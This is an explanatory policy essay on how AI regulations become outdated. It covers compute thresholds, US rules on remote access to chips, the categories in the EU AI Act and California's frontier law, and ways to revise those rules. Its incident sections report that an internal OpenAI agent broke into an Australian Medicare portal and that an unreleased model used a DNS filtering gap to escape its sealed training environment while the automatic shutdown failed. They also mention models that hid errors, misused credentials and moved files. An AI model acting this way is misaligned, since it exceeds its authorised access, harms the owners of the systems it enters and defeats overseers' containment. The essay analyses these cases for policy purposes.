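Bigger budgets push more models above a compute threshold, even as better methods let some capable models stay below it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the training compute of the largest model would be a tenth of the leading model's compute about 17 months later.

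Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the computation thresholds used in AI rules. They projected the total computation used for AI worldwide and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in past years. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. By the end of 2028 they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶.

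Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set records. It forecast about 30 above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts were made in spring 2025 and assume that earlier trends continue. The number of regulated models could differ, since some Chinese models, for example, may never go on sale in Europe.

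These forecasts give regulators a reason to raise the threshold, but o4-mini gives them a reason to lower it. Ansari reports a proposal by Erben and co-authors to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, argues that a threshold must fall as training becomes more efficient. It adds that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

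The disagreement comes from the founding fear, which combined two dangers that no single threshold can address for long. One is that the largest models will have unforeseen abilities, so the threshold should rise as those models grow. The other is that somebody will use a model to build a weapon. For that danger the threshold should fall, because a model that can help build a weapon is no safer when larger ones exist.

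### The case for keeping the number

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly agree with these criticisms and answer that the number is only a first filter. *Intolerable Risk* recommends it for finding models that deserve closer examination. The European Act uses 10²⁵ this way. It presumes that a model above the line poses a serious risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

Errors in a first filter can do little harm. Under the missile regime, a drone that crossed the threshold was almost certain to be refused an export license. An AI developer that crosses the European threshold has to write risk assessments and report incidents, but may still sell the model. A company with the money for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP can probably afford the paperwork, and most small developers never come near the threshold.

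*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest argument against replacing the compute threshold with tests of what a model can do. It argues that tests can check only for dangers someone has thought of, while a compute threshold also covers unforeseen ones and applies before the model exists. Under its proposal, officials would keep the threshold and adjust it when tests show that a model has reached a known level of ability with less computation than before. One member of the team belongs to PauseAI, a campaign group, and the paper aims to prevent all training runs above the threshold, which depends more than a reporting law does on a trigger that works before training.

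In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating the number.

The defense works well for models above the line and less well for those below it. A power to designate smaller models helps only if officials learn about them, and the purpose of a filter is to spare officials from examining every model. Officials would have known about o4-mini early because OpenAI is a large, closely watched company, but they might not hear about a distilled or fine-tuned model from an unknown developer until somebody had misused it.

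### Other triggers, and how they could date

A threshold could move automatically with the largest model. Kumar and Manning considered covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They expected this to cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. Such a rule would suit a fear of unforeseen abilities, but a developer could escape it just because a competitor had trained something bigger. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

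Tests of ability come closest to measuring the harm itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use them in their safety policies, which apply stronger security and controls to models that reach a set level of ability. But a test can go out of date even faster than a numerical limit. According to Ho and colleagues, most AI tests become so easy within years or even months that they no longer distinguish between models. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test without making it much better at real work.

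A test's result also depends on how much computation the tester lets the model use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a test with a fixed computation budget may miss improvements in how newer models use extra computation. A law that names a test would therefore need to set a budget too, and that number could also become outdated. If officials certified a model as harmless after letting it work for an hour, the certificate would be weak evidence that the model is harmless when a customer lets it work for a week.

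Spending is easier to measure than ability, so a law could cover developers whose training runs cost more than a set amount. Both better methods and falling computing prices would weaken such a limit. Epoch AI reports that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If methods also improve sixfold a year, the cost of training a model to a given ability would fall about ninefold a year, so a spending limit would miss capable models sooner than a compute limit would. Meanwhile, the cost of the largest runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year, which would bring more models above the limit.

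A company's revenue shows whether it can afford to comply better than it shows whether its models are dangerous. A revenue threshold would protect small firms, but it would miss a well-funded laboratory that had not started selling its model, or a group that gave its model away. It would also become outdated as AI spread through the economy, because ordinary companies with large sales and harmless models would cross it. Revenue makes more sense as a second condition that exempts small firms than as a sign of risk.

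### Chips that stay abroad

American limits on AI chips use a different number, the speed of the hardware, and have already gone out of date in one respect. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licenses to export advanced chips to China, for fear that Chinese companies would use them to build leading AI models for military as well as civilian purposes. The rules controlled where chips went as a proxy for who could use them.

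A Chinese company can rent time on chips in another country's data center and send its work over the internet, so it does not need to own the chips or have them in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023 the license requirement has also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. That covered a Malaysian branch that wanted to buy chips, but not one that rented them from a Malaysian company, because no chips were shipped to it.

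The government took four years to close this gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for exports of advanced chips worldwide. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of some AI models, chosen using a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 a notice in the Federal Register (2026) allowed some chip sales to China on conditions that included screening out unauthorized remote users.

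The rule that now covers renting took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said that advances in cloud computing had made it "increasingly possible" to use American chips remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centers already serving such customers had 90 days to get a license. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on trained models.

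The gap was partly a drafting problem, since companies could rent computing power long before 2022. But the amount available to rent grew as more countries built large AI data centers. Renting became a realistic way to train a leading model, so a rule about shipments covered less of what its drafters feared.

The new rule defines "significant" with another number, 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, the limit equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At full speed, which no real data center sustains, hardware at that limit would take about five months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than four years to reach 10²⁶.

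A Chinese company that stays just under the limit would therefore struggle to match the largest American training runs today. But the limit is fixed, and if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, the same number of rented chips will produce in 2028 what would have taken about ten times as many in late 2026. The limit does avoid one weakness of the thresholds in AI safety rules, because it covers computing power used to run models as well as to train them.

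The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as a single system. Training one huge model requires linked sites, but a customer who wants to run thousands of copies of a finished model can rent from several separate sites, each below the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and the firm expects the limit and how sites are added together to be among the main points of dispute.

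## The categories in AI rules, and their provisions for revision

AI laws depend on categories as well as numbers. A law may cover only listed uses of AI, only the model but not the software around it, only models a company has released, or only certain kinds of catastrophe. Drafters chose these categories to suit the AI they knew and the harms they feared. In 2026 two OpenAI systems got into places they were not supposed to reach, and the main AI laws of Europe and California barely covered either event.

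### What the drafters feared

The EU's AI Act was a response to several pressures rather than a single disaster. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that the European Commission chose binding rules because experts had found gaps in existing law, civil society groups wanted mandatory duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by use, banning a few uses, setting strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leaving most others alone.

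In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything, so it had no obvious place in a law organized by use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date, says Parliament and the national governments changed the draft to include a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of September 2025 came out of a fear of catastrophe. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a stricter bill and asked for an expert report, in which Bommasani and colleagues warned that early choices about governing a technology tend to persist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, defines the catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a scale of harm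 that no AI model had caused.

The governor signed the state's law on companion chatbots two weeks later, after parents said that chatbots had encouraged their teenage children to harm themselves. The chatbot law followed the more familiar pattern of responding to harm that had already happened, while the frontier law and much of the EU Act rested on forecasts. Drafters who work from a forecast are not tied to the details of one accident, but they have to guess what form the harm will take.

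### A health portal and a sealed laboratory

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

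OpenAI later told the Australian agency responsible that the agent had found a way to make the server follow instructions without a password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security team had noted the breach by August 12 but did not email the agency until September 10, twelve weeks after the breach. The agency's staff did not see the email for another day and a half.

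The second event took place inside OpenAI's training environment, which was supposed to be offline. On September 20, an unreleased research model trying to answer a question found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it repaired the containment.

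### Whether the laws cover them

The EU Act probably covers neither event, because it excludes the research, testing and development of a model before its provider puts it on the market. It also excludes models that developers build and use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as quoted from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That exclusion would help OpenAI less, since a company that intends to sell a model is not building it only for science.

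If the Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI had already released, the Act's duties would apply to the model. Developers must report any "serious incident", but the breach would probably still not be one. The term covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

One European duty starts earlier, requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. The Commission may therefore know that a model exists months before its release, without being told what it did during tests.

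California's law covers more of a company's internal activity, defining catastrophic risk to include the risks of developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and send state officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use. OpenAI reads its duties fairly narrowly, writing that its processes cover released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around human oversight.

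Both OpenAI systems would probably come under the California law's general duties, provided their training passed its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It is less clear that OpenAI had to report the events. The Medicare breach injured nobody and did little damage, so it hardly looks like a "critical safety incident" under the Act. The September event comes closer, because developers must report a model that uses deception to defeat their controls if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether slipping through a gap in a filter is deception. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, but the Act does not require them to warn the owner of a computer that their model has broken into.

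Australia has responded with plans for its own law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator, penalties for companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, and a possible crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. As described, liability for that crime would depend on who developed the model, whether or not they had released it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. A court ruling raised a similar doubt about the American hacking law by holding that only a person can "access" a computer.

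### Four categories under strain

*Release.* Rules that start a developer's duties at release treat it as a proxy for the moment when a model can first affect outsiders. That made sense when an unreleased model could only answer its developer's staff, but the proxy fails once developers give unreleased models tools and let them act for hours at a time. In *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, Kanchwala describes several more examples from the middle of 2026, in which unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online.

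Models can even be more dangerous before release than after it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their abilities. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI has since organized its safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Most of the EU's duties begin at the third stage.

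Release is still a useful checkpoint. On September 28 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company had to weigh its greater persistence against unauthorized behavior. But a company can keep using a model it has held back, and duties tied to release do not apply during that time. Drafters had a good reason to exempt unreleased models, since most experimental models harm nobody and paperwork for each would be a heavy burden. A law could start the duties when a developer first lets a model act outside a sealed environment. That would have covered the Medicare agent, but not the September model, whose environment was supposed to be sealed.

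*The single model.* Both laws attach their heaviest duties to a model, but an agent broke into the portal. An agent is a model with tools, instructions and an internet connection, and the model could not have broken in without that connection. OpenAI treats a test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better software around the model can draw out more. Its security tests also found that agents could communicate across tasks that were meant to be isolated, so copies of a model that are harmless individually might do more together. A developer who reports on each model separately could miss this.

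*Lists of uses.* The EU's high-risk list may last better than the other categories because it mostly describes effects on people. An unfair hiring system is unfair whatever method it uses. The list's weakness is that classification depends largely on what the provider intends the system to do. Research on medical spending is not a high-risk use, and nobody intended the agent to break into anything. California's chatbot law applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. That definition should last longer than a list of products, although it leaves room for dispute about general assistants that some people treat as friends.

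*Named catastrophes.* OpenAI's framework covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release suits this danger better than testing before. California's statute has a shorter list, without manipulation, and sets a minimum of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, for a single incident. A thousand small break-ins by copies of one agent could do great damage without any one reaching that minimum.

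A list does tell companies what to test for, and a high minimum keeps officials from receiving more reports than they can handle. California's figures seem reasonable for the duty to plan against disaster, but they suit the duty to report much less well, because the warnings of a disaster are usually smaller than the disaster. The *Eastland*, for example, nearly capsized eleven years before its fatal capsize.

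### Who can change what

The two laws differ a good deal in how easily officials can revise these categories.

| Category | EU AI Act | California's frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | Commission can add high-risk uses within eight existing areas; new areas and new bans need a new law | No such list |
| Which models count | Commission can change the compute threshold | New statute; a state agency recommends changes each year |
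| Release as the starting point | New law | New statute |
| Named catastrophes | Commission can have the code of practice revised | New statute; outside the yearly review |

To change the Act itself, the Commission uses a *delegated act*, a measure that EU lawmakers have authorized it to adopt alone. Parliament or the national governments then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period. An objection takes a majority of all members of Parliament, or a large majority of governments that also represents most of the EU's population. A delegated act therefore passes by default, unlike a new law, which needs organized support.

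The Act also requires the Commission to check once a year whether the lists of high-risk and banned uses need changing, according to SpringLex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*, an unofficial copy of the text from before the 2026 amendments. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas. The yearly checks continue only while the Commission has the power to adopt delegated acts. That power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments oppose it.

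California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year afterward. Any change needs a majority in both chambers of the legislature and the governor's signature. The review covers only those definitions, so it will not cover the list of catastrophes even if that list goes out of date first, much as the reviews of the digital-lock ban could not change the ban itself.

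The companies can revise their own plans much faster. Under the California law, a large developer must review its plan every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This keeps the details current without legislators having to write them, but it lets the companies that the law is meant to restrain decide what those details are. OpenAI calls most of the risk tiers for loss of control in its framework exploratory, so they are likely to change.

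### The first revisions

The largest changes to the EU Act so far came through an ordinary law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, rather than through delegated acts. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Parliament voted for it by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, on June 16, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. It took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

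The package postponed those duties by 16 months for the listed uses, to December 2027, and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028, partly because technical standards were missing. The Act states many of its high-risk requirements as goals, and European standards bodies were supposed to supply the detail. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first standard came out in October 2026, and the others were still in progress. The arrangement resembles the one for crewless ships, and it failed at the step of turning goals into detail that a company can follow.

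The amendments also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Software could already produce both in 2024, so the original list of bans had missed an existing harm more than it had gone out of date. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which no longer covers AI in a product that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger people. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports a new mechanism that lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where laws on products such as toys and medical devices already contain similar ones.

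*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a before-and-after guide on a website about the Act, lists eleven changes. None of them makes the duties of general-purpose developers start before release. Lawmakers could hardly have reacted to the Medicare breach, because OpenAI reported it to Australia about six weeks after the amendments took effect.

Colorado's 2024 act imposed a duty of care on companies that develop or use AI to make important decisions about people. Legislators first revised it in August 2025, before any company had to obey it, by delaying its start date from February to June 2026.

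### Lobbying and uncertainty

Easy revision can weaken a law, since the companies it regulates can lobby at every round, as they can when a sunset clause comes up for renewal. Much of the omnibus fits this worry. Besides the delays, it reduced a duty to "ensure" that staff understand AI to a duty to "take measures to support" their understanding.

The same package also tightened the rules. It added the two bans and gave the EU's AI Office new powers to demand information, order remedies and impose fines. Penalties for a continuing breach can reach 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day it lasts. Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism of the package in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", and says that Brussels mainly bought itself time.

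The complaint about uncertainty has stronger support. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that negotiators had expected to agree in late April, but that a dispute over products already covered by safety law delayed them. The final text appeared on July 24, nine days before the original deadline. Companies that had spent money early to prepare for August were no better off than those that had waited. After two or three such delays, waiting becomes the sensible policy, and the next deadline will have less effect.

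Both objections are stronger against a package of changes than against a single adjustment. When legislators reopen a whole act, anyone with a grievance can raise it, and provisions that work may be bargained away with those that don't. A delegated act that only changes the compute threshold gives lobbyists much less to bargain over. It can also include a fixed notice period, so that a developer planning a training run knows which figure will apply. This is a reason to put the features most likely to become outdated, such as thresholds and lists, where officials can change them one at a time. However, fewer elected people examine delegated acts, and a Commission under pressure could use them to loosen the rules as well as tighten them.

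### Rules that state when they stop being valid

Another approach is to revise a rule when a stated condition changes, and otherwise leave it alone. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, proposes that documents governing AI should carry "epoch limits", meaning a statement of the circumstances under which they cease to be valid. He takes the idea from aviation, where a standard called DO-330 governs the software tools that manufacturers use to get aircraft software certified. Its rules for reusing an approved tool distinguish three situations:

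1. If the tool and its surroundings are unchanged, the approval stands.
2. If only the surroundings have changed, the manufacturer must show that the new ones are equivalent.
3. If the tool itself has changed, somebody must work out which parts of the approval still hold and renew the rest.

The manufacturer must provide the proof, or the approval lapses. Zietsman wants each AI document to list the events that would end its validity, a date for rechecking it regardless, and the person responsible for starting that check. He reports finding no such requirement for AI governance documents in any of the nine regulated sectors he examined. The closest was American guidance on medical devices that contain AI, under which manufacturers set out in advance the changes they may make and the performance results that would require them to return to the regulator.

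He is writing about documents such as the standing instructions for an AI agent, but the idea also applies to statutes. The Board of Trade could have written in 1894 that its lifeboat table applied only while no emigrant ship exceeded 13,000 tons, just above the largest then afloat. That condition would have forced a revision years before the *Titanic*. A compute threshold could apply until a model below it outperforms the weakest model above it. The EU's exemption for models in testing could apply until one of them reaches an outside network without permission.

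In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) makes a related proposal for government bodies that use AI. They would agree in advance which abilities or patterns of incidents automatically trigger independent review or tighter access, and they would review their arrangements every three or six months regardless. Xavier presents this as a way to avoid choosing between acting too early and acting too late.

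Stated conditions would answer part of the lobbying objection, because a company could not reopen a rule just by complaining about it. They would also tell developers what kind of event might change the law. But drafters can write conditions only for changes they can imagine. In 1984 nobody in Congress would have thought to require a review of the hacking law once software could shop for people.

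Zietsman's default, under which a document loses its force until somebody renews it, suits an instruction file that its owner can rewrite quickly. For a safety law, it would work like a sunset clause with an unpredictable date, and a developer could gain by causing the event that ended the rule. It would be safer to keep the rule in force and require a vote on changing it within a set time.

Someone also has to learn that the condition has been met. OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach only in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A condition about unreleased models would depend on companies reporting such findings, and neither the EU Act nor California's law clearly required OpenAI to report this one.
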